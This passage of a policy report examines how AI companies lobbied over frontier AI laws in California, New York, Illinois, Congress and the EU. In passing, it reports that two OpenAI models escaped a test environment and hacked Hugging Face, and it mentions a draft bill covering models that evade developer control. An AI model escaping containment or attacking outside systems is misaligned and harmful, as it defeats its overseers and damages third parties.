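Much of this is close to what Anthropic asked for in 2024. Anthropic wanted the state to require published plans without prescribing their contents, limit early enforcement mainly to honesty about those plans, drop the cloud checks and allow 15 days for incident reports. SB 53 did all of that but left out the other half of Anthropic's proposal, that a developer with a poor plan should share liability if a catastrophe happened. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025.

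The resemblance doesn't prove that Anthropic designed the law. The working group and the veto message both pushed Wiener towards a lighter bill, and he needed Newsom's signature. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill quoted a warning that early measures based on limited evidence might prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared. A legislator facing that dilemma could choose a disclosure law without any help from a company.

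OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, the company warned about the burden on smaller firms: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." It also asked for a safe harbour that would treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they met certain other commitments, such as agreements with the federal government.

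*The Safe Harbor Trap*, by the blogger nomadsvagabonds, reports that the Assembly's appropriations committee then removed the bill's compulsory outside audits, which would not have started until 2030, and raised the threshold for covered developers from $100 million to $500 million. The higher threshold addressed OpenAI's complaint about smaller firms. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, wrote that tech industry lobbying came before the weakening of the law. That order is consistent with lobbying having caused the changes, but the committee could have had other motives, including the cost to the state. California's appropriations committees usually announce such cuts without a public debate, so there is much less of a public record of this step than of the amendments to SB 1047.

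SB 53 probably became law because it met most of the objections that had led Newsom to veto SB 1047. He had promised in his veto message to work with the legislature on another approach, and his own experts had since reported. Anthropic's support made it harder to argue that the industry could not accept the bill, and the Senate's rejection of a federal moratorium in July had left the states free to act. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* described the signing as the end of a "years-long lobbying battle". Companies very probably influenced the text, though the evidence for this is weaker than for SB 1047. Those that wanted no law failed to stop it.

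OpenAI has since described its role more favorably. In April 2026, a spokesperson cited its work with lawmakers in California and New York to pass safety frameworks (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). That account is consistent with lobbying against SB 53 if OpenAI was negotiating over the wording, but it leaves out the company's opposition to the bill.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. A month earlier, two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the rules might also be necessary. OpenAI had made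 the same point about costs a year before, when it was arguing for fewer rules. The hack is reason enough for the new position, but OpenAI could also benefit commercially, and we can't tell from the request alone which mattered more.

### The RAISE Act: six months between two texts

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. New York governors often bargain this way. The governor and legislative leaders agree on changes in private, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes afterwards. Hochul signed the final version in March 2026.

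The most important change was to the ban on risky releases. The June version barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Field reports that Hochul's version removed this clause. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Field also reports that developers got more time to disclose incidents, though still much less than California allows.

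Field calls the result much more favourable to technology companies, which is fair overall, but a few changes made the bill stricter. The June version set the threshold for critical harm at 100 people killed or seriously injured, while the final law covers incidents with more than 50. The final law also created a new state office to oversee developers.

Several groups had publicly tried to influence Hochul. The AI Alliance had run its advertisements against the bill, Leading the Future was attacking its author, Alex Bores, and more than 150 parents had asked the governor to sign it unchanged. This shows that industry groups wanted a weaker law and that Hochul produced one, but it doesn't link any edit to a specific request. The Alliance's complaint that the bill was "unworkable", for instance, could apply to almost any clause.

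A competing explanation is that Hochul used California's SB 53 as her template. Newsom signed SB 53 while the RAISE Act was still awaiting Hochul's decision, and that October CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) discussed the two side by side. New York's new definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as SB 53. If Hochul was following SB 53, she would have dropped the ban on risky releases simply because SB 53 had no such ban. She also had a reason to avoid standing out, since President Trump had issued an order threatening states with "onerous" AI laws eight days before she signed.

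However, the template and the lobbying may not be separate causes. Companies that complain about a patchwork of state laws would naturally ask New York to copy California, especially since California's law is milder. An email or draft from the negotiations could show who first proposed doing so. Lobbying did not stop the RAISE Act from becoming law. On the public evidence, it probably helped change the act's text, but nobody has shown which lobbyists obtained which change.

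### Illinois: OpenAI and Anthropic on opposite sides

The clearest evidence against a single industry position comes from Illinois. On 4 February 2026, Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced Senate Bill 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability. According to PPC Land, the bill reached the Senate's committee on AI and social media two weeks later.

The shield would cover catastrophes, including any that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly" and had published safety, security and transparency reports. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes a WIRED report that the shield would apply to models with over $100 million in computing costs, which probably includes those of OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and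 Meta, so all five companies stood to gain from it.

OpenAI supported the bill, saying it reduced the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic backed a different bill, SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain injuries to children.

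The legal scholars in Munis's article mostly sided with Anthropic. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that when a company engages in highly dangerous activities, its state of mind doesn't usually matter legally, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI is involved. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has helped legislators write bills that would increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible". The bill did require a public safety plan, but had no means of enforcing one.

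In written testimony on 12 May, OpenAI withdrew its support for the shield and endorsed mandatory outside audits, which it had not done before in any state, according to X-Risk Daily's *OpenAI reverses course, backs mandatory third-party AI safety audits in Illinois* (2026). Its reasons are uncertain. The shield had attracted bad publicity and had little chance of passing. But OpenAI had also told a Senate committee in April that it saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in "advancing aligned frameworks", so it was already open to a law like theirs.

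OpenAI and Anthropic ended up supporting SB 315, the bill that became law in July. The House passed it unanimously, and five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

SB 3444 did not pass despite OpenAI's backing, and there is no evidence that OpenAI wrote the bill or that lobbying changed its text or outcome. The company's support still shows that it was willing to go beyond resisting new duties and ask for protection from ordinary liability law.

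Illinois legislators kept the audit requirement in SB 315 despite an objection from the trade group TechNet. On 20 May TechNet told a committee that the audits would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. This was a reasonable technical objection, similar to one Andreessen Horowitz had raised against the audits in SB 1047. California had removed the same requirement from SB 53 less than a year earlier, when OpenAI was lobbying against that bill, whereas OpenAI supported SB 315.

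## Tracing lobbying through the fight over federal preemption

By July 2026, opponents of frontier AI laws had lost in California, New York and Illinois. Since early 2025 they had also been trying to get Congress to override state AI laws, which would undo such losses all at once. Congress rejected the idea twice in 2025, and President Trump then tried to achieve part of it by executive order.

### The merits of a single national rule

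The most common argument for preemption is the cost of complying with many different laws. Jai Ramaswamy, chief legal and policy officer of Andreessen Horowitz, made this argument to Bloomberg reporters Birnbaum and Seddiq (2026) in *Spending money, lobbying, and cultivating relationships with Trump*, saying that large corporations have lawyers and compliance budgets that a few people starting a company in a garage don't have.

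Critics of preemption reply that the state laws differ without contradicting each other. For Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a reporter asked supporters of preemption for examples of AI laws that a company couldn't comply with at the same time. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that state legislation used 57 definitions of AI, but he gave no example of a contradiction. Keeping track of 57 definitions would still cost money. That cost is a weaker argument for preempting frontier safety laws than for preempting laws on hiring or chatbots, because California and New York put their heaviest frontier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

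Another argument, made in a16z's *Preemption Explained*, is that Congress should lead in regulating commerce between states, while states police harmful conduct within their borders. A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so one state's rule about training affects customers in the other 49. The firm cites the Biden Justice Department's warning that California's pork rules would force the whole industry to conform to the strictest state. But the Supreme Court let California's pork law stand in 2023. That decision makes it harder to argue that the Constitution already forbids state AI laws, though nobody in this dispute doubts that Congress could override them.

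Supporters also appeal to national security. White House AI adviser David Sacks said that 50 state regimes could "jeopardize America’s lead in the AI race", according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Obsolete counters that China regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has been catching up anyway. A better version of the argument is that engineered pandemics and large cyberattacks cross state lines. That supports passing a strong federal law, but it doesn't justify blocking state laws before one exists.

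Butler (2025) argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that the record of the past decade counts against preemption, because the states acted on privacy, online safety and AI while Congress did not. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to even a three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at the December 2026 panel in Washington that Keith reported on.

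Much of the disagreement is about what would replace the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte said in February 2025 that "We can't preempt something with nothing", according to Obsolete. Within a few months he was a leading supporter of a bill to preempt state laws without replacing them.

### The ten-year moratorium

The idea seems to have come from Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank funded partly by Google and Amazon. He proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan, and Obsolete compared the companies' requests.

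| Organisation | Request in early 2025 | Later position on the moratorium |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption, with a "purely voluntary" national framework | Its chief lobbyist publicly supported preemption |
| Meta | Preemption of state laws that conflict with the administration's agenda | Lobbied for it |
| Google | Preemption, with one national framework for frontier models | Lobbied for it |
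| Andreessen Horowitz | Preemption of state limits on developing models | Marc Andreessen promoted it online |
| Amazon | None, though it complained of a "growing patchwork" | Lobbied for it |
| Microsoft | None | Lobbied for it |
| Anthropic | None | Lobbied against it |

The trade association TechNet came closest to requesting a moratorium. It wanted a halt to state laws on developing frontier models until national standards existed. The moratorium the House passed in May, as part of President Trump's budget bill, went much further. It would have blocked states from enforcing AI laws for ten years without creating a national standard.

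Nobody has shown who first proposed that clause. A political consultant who advised its opponents told Obsolete that it began as a coordinated effort by companies already facing state bills. A technology lobbyist called it a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and said the larger companies wanted the same thing but thought it greedy to ask. Both spoke anonymously. Their accounts are compatible if the companies shared the aim and Andreessen Horowitz pushed hardest for the extreme version.

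The lobbying that followed was partly a joint effort. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* reported that Chip Pickering, who heads the trade association INCOMPAS, lobbied for the moratorium on behalf of members that include Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025) reported that companies largely left the public argument to such associations. American Edge, a nonprofit to which Meta has given tens of millions of dollars, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements supporting the moratorium. This is good evidence of an open coalition, but the coalition didn't include the whole industry. Anthropic lobbied Congress against the moratorium even though it belonged to TechNet, as Albergotti reported in *Sources*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the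 measure "far too blunt an instrument".

Opposition to the moratorium was unusually broad. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement about Democratic senator Maria Cantwell's campaign against the measure, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress also opposed it.

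Supporters had chosen a budget bill because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Every clause of a budget bill must affect the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money. The Senate's parliamentarian accepted this, which surprised people on both sides. But if every Democrat voted against the moratorium, four Republicans would be enough to remove it, and at least four had told Bloomberg they had doubts.

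One of them was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that Cruz negotiated a compromise with her that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws. According to Obsolete, the new wording would not have protected the laws it was supposed to exempt. Blackburn withdrew from the compromise, citing "problems with the language", and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

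The vote to remove the clause overstates the opposition to it. Even Cruz voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the clause, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. After Blackburn withdrew her support, senators had little to gain by defending a clause that was likely to fail. Cruz claimed that the compromise could have "passed easily" and blamed "outside interests" for its collapse (WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*). He had reason to exaggerate, but the compromise, a five-year moratorium, may well have come close to passing.

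Even so, the result is strong evidence of a limit on the industry's influence. Its allies got the clause through the House and past the Senate's budget rules, but they lost the support of a Republican Senate once Republican governors and conservative organisations objected. Tennessee's music business, which has its own commercial interests, also opposed the clause, so this wasn't simply a case of the public defeating a lobby.

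### The defence bill and the executive order

OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress again by August, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). The annual defence bill gave them another opportunity in November. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led the effort to add preemption to the bill.

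The defence bill is also the best-documented example of Andreessen Horowitz's access. A senior Republican aide told Birnbaum and Seddiq that the firm's lobbyist, Collin McCune, was the first outsider to get a call about the plan, and that he supported it at once and helped to coordinate Sacks, Scalise and Cruz. This is much more specific than general claims about the firm's influence. But by the aide's account, officials were already considering the plan when they called McCune, so it doesn't show that the plan was his.

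The proposed text was not public while the attempt was under way, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025). Business Ghana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* cites a source who said negotiators were considering leaving child safety and transparency to the states, which might have spared much of California's SB 53. But without a published text, critics could only guess what they were opposing. Congressional negotiators left preemption out of the bill in early December, according to Axios (2025).

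The White House had floated an executive order in November, and Trump signed it on 11 December, within a week of the defeat. A person close to the White House told Birnbaum and Seddiq that Andreessen Horowitz had helped draft it, and the order echoes the firm's argument that the Constitution bars states from regulating a national AI market. One anonymous source and a similar argument make the firm's involvement likely, but they don't show which parts it wrote.

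A former White House official went further and said that the firm could veto almost any AI proposal. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, replied that only Trump has a veto over policy and that only the American people's interest guides the administration. McCune also said that Trump alone makes the administration's AI policy. Both men would be expected to deny the claim whether or not it was true. Evidence of a veto would be a proposal that the White House favoured and then dropped after the firm objected, and no one has publicly identified one.

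Andreessen Horowitz has close links to officials. Sriram Krishnan was a partner there before he became a senior White House adviser on AI, a post he held until June 2026, according to the Revolving Door Project's *Marc Andreessen*. Sacks often met the firm's lobbying staff. The firm doubled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in 2025, but it was also a difficult ally. Birnbaum and Seddiq report that Microsoft and Amazon told lawmakers they would compromise on federal standards, while Andreessen Horowitz rejected any proposal that would place major new rules on AI development. This disagreement is evidence against a single plan for the whole industry.

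Firms can influence an executive order more easily than an act of Congress because they need to persuade only the president and a few advisers, who can work in private and without a vote. But an order can do much less. The preemption order directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days, but that review and two other agencies' tasks had stalled by May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

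Trump's order worked better as a signal to Republican legislators than as law. State legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the president's position mattered more in some states that his party runs. The White House told Utah's legislators in a single sentence that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which then stalled. In Florida, the Republican speaker of the House cited Trump's position when his chamber refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill.

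### The White House framework and the bipartisan draft

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a four-page framework for Congress. In it, the White House said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers for other people's unlawful use of their products, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children.

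These limits are close to what Andreessen Horowitz wanted. In early 2025 the firm asked for an end to state restrictions on developing models. In December it published a plan for a federal law that combined some transparency rules with penalties for people who misuse AI. Two congressional aides told Birnbaum and Seddiq that leading Republicans had used this plan as their starting point. The aides' account is better evidence of the firm's influence than the resemblance between the limits and its proposals, because many opponents of regulation would rather punish misuse than regulate developers.

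House Republican leaders hoped to attach preemption to a package of child safety bills, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. A proposal from Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan got the most attention. Their draft of 4 June would impose a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build models. It would also require independent audits every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, as Broadband Breakfast reported. The draft was far stricter than the White House framework or Andreessen Horowitz's plan, even if that plan was the starting point.

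A few days later, Shaw (2026) reported another kind of access in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. The ITI Institute, which belongs to a trade association called the Information Technology Industry Council, had flown a dozen congressional aides to Austin in late May for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to the Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors of two Democrats, Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee.

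Obernolte and Trahan published their draft four days after the trip ended. The council's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised it and said he looked forward to working on "preemptive federal AI legislation". J.B. Branch of Public Citizen objected that the draft "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms".

The trip is solid evidence that companies paid for time with people who would handle the bill, but it does little to show that they shaped the draft, because 269 pages take longer than four days to write. According to Shaw, the association and its members had been lobbying for voluntary standards, but the draft made safety audits compulsory. The trip could have had more influence on later versions. A researcher could test that by comparing the clauses the companies discussed in Austin with the changes these aides' offices later requested.

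The advocacy group Demand Progress organised a letter in which more than 130 groups asked congressional leaders to reject the draft. The signatories included the service workers' union SEIU, Common Cause and Public Citizen, according to the Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Demand Progress had also gathered more than 140 groups to oppose the 2025 moratorium. By the tests applied to the industry, these groups are an open coalition running a coordinated campaign.

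Colin McGlynn of Demand Progress exaggerated when he said the bill would stop "the only legal safeguards we have" against harms such as pornographic deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide. The draft would have kept state rules on how people use AI, along with general consumer protection law. But his claim had some basis, because the line between rules on building a model and rules on using it is unclear. A requirement that developers train chatbots not to encourage suicide could count as either.

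The letter also argued that no patchwork exists, because states had deliberately harmonised the few regulatory laws they had passed. That is mostly true of the frontier laws, which share definitions and differ on details such as reporting deadlines. The argument is less convincing for AI law in general, since Shaw counts more than 100 AI bills enacted across 38 states in 2025.

The Institute for Law & AI took a position between the two sides. It opposed passing the draft as written but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

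### Anthropic's own draft bill

Anthropic had fought the 2025 moratorium, and on 10 June 2026 it asked Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* give its main terms:

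- Developers would publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department.
- Registered independent evaluators would assess them. The developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.
- Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
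- No other federal body could suspend a model.
- The law would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

Safety advocates attacked the draft within hours. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who argued that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. Commerce would have to show that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. States would lose the power to suspend a model. Alex Bores pointed out that Anthropic's June framework had made preemption conditional on a federal regime at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. He thought the draft failed that test and was weaker in places than existing state laws.

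Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He preferred its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, but judged it weaker than that act overall. He also criticised it for not requiring evaluators to hold government licences, since without them evaluators might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. David Sacks, by contrast, complained that its definition of frontier models could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to the Russian-language article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026).

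Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied on 18 October. thezvi quotes long extracts from the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In them, Cimino says the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some things the company wanted. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause and reconsider the thresholds. He defended the role of the courts because the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse", and said the draft would leave the government's other national security powers in place.

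Cimino defended the threshold by saying that it came directly from California law. The numbers do, but California uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft used them to limit when the government could stop a model, which is a much more demanding test. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) overstated the threshold's effect when it concluded that the government could not regulate a model that threatened fewer people. The threshold applied only to the power to suspend a model, and the draft would also have required developers to test their models, publish safety frameworks and submit to independent evaluation.

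Anthropic had a commercial reason to want a high bar, since the government had forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock, who had no such interest, acknowledged that someone who took safety seriously might also limit these powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Both motives probably contributed, but the draft alone can't show how much each mattered.

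The episode shows that a company can support regulation without accepting whatever regulation legislators choose. Anthropic lobbied privately for its own version, as its opponents do, and that version would have replaced state laws it had publicly supported. The episode also shows that publishing a proposal can help its critics. Two days after the text appeared, Anthropic was promising changes, whereas critics of the defence-bill plan had to argue against a text that was not public.

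### Congress in December 2026

No preemption law has passed. The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the June draft and would leave in place state laws protecting minors and state rules for companies that deploy or use AI. In September, Obernolte told a broadband industry conference that the pieces of the package could be combined for a House vote in December, Saxena reported. That now looks unlikely, because Trahan is rewriting the act without his agreement. Her version would also require developers to disclose and audit their use of AI systems to help build successor systems, according to Lau and colleagues.

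In the Senate, Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been working on an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who called it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Unnamed sources cited in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* said disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold at one point. If they are right, a company that supports regulation delayed a safety bill, though it is unclear from the report whether Anthropic wanted stronger or weaker terms.

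The Democratic victories in November have weakened the industry's position. Under Trahan's federal minimum, companies would still face the differences between state laws that they have spent two years trying to remove. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are protective enough to remain in force. This is easy to judge for a reporting deadline, but much harder when one law requires audits and another relies on lawsuits.

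## Tracing lobbying through the EU AI Act

In most of the American cases, the evidence that could settle whether lobbying affected the outcome is a private document, such as an early draft or a letter to a governor's office. The European Union has released some such documents because its law gives the public a right to request them. Researchers can also compare several published versions of the AI Act. The European Commission proposes a law, the elected Parliament and the Council (the member states' governments) each decide what changes they want, and all three then negotiate the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. For the AI Act, this process lasted from 2021 to December 2023.

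### What the public can see

The EU's transparency register is a public database that lists organisations trying to influence EU institutions, along with their interests and budgets. It had 17,501 entries in 2026, according to Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say*. Senior Commission officials and their closest advisers may meet lobbyists only if they are registered, and must publish information about the meetings, according to the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025). This makes the EU's records more useful than American lobbying reports, which name only the bodies that a company contacted.

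The rules are looser outside the Commission. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) must disclose their meetings, but the Parliament recommends, rather than requires, that they meet only registered lobbyists. Dagens PS' *Google fick 302 möten i Bryssel* cites a Financial Times estimate that EU lawmakers have had about 29,000 meetings with unregistered organisations. The figure is an estimate because the Financial Times found errors and gaps in the MEPs' entries. Member states' offices in Brussels follow such rules only if their governments choose to, according to the Transparency Register's guidelines.

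Requests for documents can reveal what a company asked for, which the register doesn't show. They can be used to get documents from the Commission but not from individual MEPs. In one case described by the European Ombudsman, the Commission found three requested documents in a department's folders but said it did not hold them because they didn't meet its criteria for registering documents. In December 2024 the Commission also adopted rules that presume confidentiality for proceedings under two other digital laws, according to Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency*. A transparency group and two individuals have asked an EU court to annul parts of the rules (Access Info's *Joint legal challenge filed against European Commission's new access to documents rules* (2025)).

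Corporate Europe Observatory, often with the German group LobbyControl, has done much of the work of obtaining and comparing these documents. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, and Corporate Europe Observatory argues that large technology companies should not be treated as just another stakeholder. But it has published many of the documents it relies on, so others can check its conclusions. The documents also show what individual companies wanted, whereas the software study of European Parliament texts covered only associations and other groups.

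### OpenAI's 2022 paper

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the draft Act. Perrigo's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023) made it public. The white paper was mainly about the "high-risk" category, which carries strict duties such as traceability and human oversight. OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

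| OpenAI's request | The adopted Act |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | Granted, but the Act has separate binding duties for general-purpose models |
| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if its output could pass for a person's work, and rely on labelling | Granted: companies must label deepfakes and tell people when they are dealing with AI |
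| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Largely granted: a company may conclude that its system poses no significant risk, but must register it |
| Allow quick safety updates without a long official assessment | No general exemption: a substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment |

The match is close. Perrigo quotes Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties group: "They got what they asked for." She meant the Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023, which the article calls the final text, but her comment is also fairly accurate for the adopted Act.

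It is much less clear that the paper caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had also argued that duties should fall on companies that put AI to risky uses, not on those that build general-purpose systems. The issue was still unsettled in March 2023, when the Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed classifying systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, six months after OpenAI had argued against it. MEPs recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, four of them with OpenAI, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The Parliament then dropped the idea and created separate duties for "foundation models", which people can adapt to many uses.

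Legislators had their own reasons to reconsider. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) notes that ChatGPT's popularity surprised them. The conservative MEP Axel Voss objected that the high-risk label would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". His objection is reasonable, since the same model can write a recipe or rank job applicants. The evidence suggests that the companies together influenced this part of the law, but it doesn't show how much OpenAI contributed. OpenAI also ended up with duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

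OpenAI told Perrigo that it wrote the paper at policymakers' request. Under the register's rules, replies to "direct and specific requests" for facts or expertise don't count as lobbying, according to the Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2022). But the paper went beyond supplying facts, because it recommended scrapping an amendment.

Critics also accused OpenAI of hypocrisy because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. The charge is only partly fair. Altman had asked the US Congress to license the most powerful systems. OpenAI opposed a different rule in Brussels, and a company could consistently support licensing but not that rule.

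### The dispute over foundation models

The Parliament's June 2023 text would have required developers of foundation models to deal with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Companies then lobbied the Commission and the national governments.

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023. Industry and trade associations had 84 of them (87%), civil society had 12, and researchers had one. For MEPs, it searched for mentions of AI in the titles and related fields of meeting records that the website Parltrack had collected on 12 October. Industry had 185 of the 277 meetings it found (67%), up from 56% in 2019–2022. This method misses meetings that had vague titles or that MEPs never recorded. In March 2024, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) put industry's share of the 2023 Commission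 meetings at 78%, probably lower because it covered the whole year.

The papers that Sweden's government released show that Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles. They also show that Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and that Google wanted rules only for the most capable models, and only when companies deployed them for high-risk uses.

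Corporate Europe Observatory also accuses Microsoft of having inside knowledge of the trilogues. On 13 October Microsoft asked negotiators to regulate only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that the negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Microsoft may well have had a source, since many people take part in trilogues. But Google had suggested focusing on the most capable models in early September, so Microsoft could have got the idea elsewhere.

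In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct without sanctions, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the three governments' resistance. France had a promising start-up to protect, Mistral AI, which had raised €105 million within weeks of its launch, and Germany had Aleph Alpha.

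Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs, was a shareholder in Mistral, its adviser and its main lobbyist. In office he had said "we need more regulation", but in 2023 he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. He also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's ethics authority had forbidden him to lobby his former government colleagues or own shares in technology companies, and his Mistral shares reportedly earned him €23 million. These facts raise a serious question about conflicts of interest, but Corporate Europe Observatory's account doesn't identify a particular contact that broke the lobbying ban.

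The best evidence that start-ups influenced the French government comes from Stanislas Polu, a founder of the AI company Dust, who attended a dinner with President Macron to which Mistral was also invited. Polu wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the state make an announcement based on it the next. He may have overestimated his influence, and his remark doesn't show that the announcement was about the AI Act.

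In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued for regulating uses of AI instead of models, and the government took the same position. But the economy ministry was interested in AI before those meetings. An internal memo in April had recommended making the ministry "visible" in the field. A government that wanted a national AI industry might have opposed rules on models without much lobbying.

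According to *France's Mistral dials up call for EU AI Act to fix rules*, Mistral denied lobbying to block the rules and said that the Act should regulate applications instead of the companies that make models. But for a developer, that position differs little in practice from asking for no rules on models.

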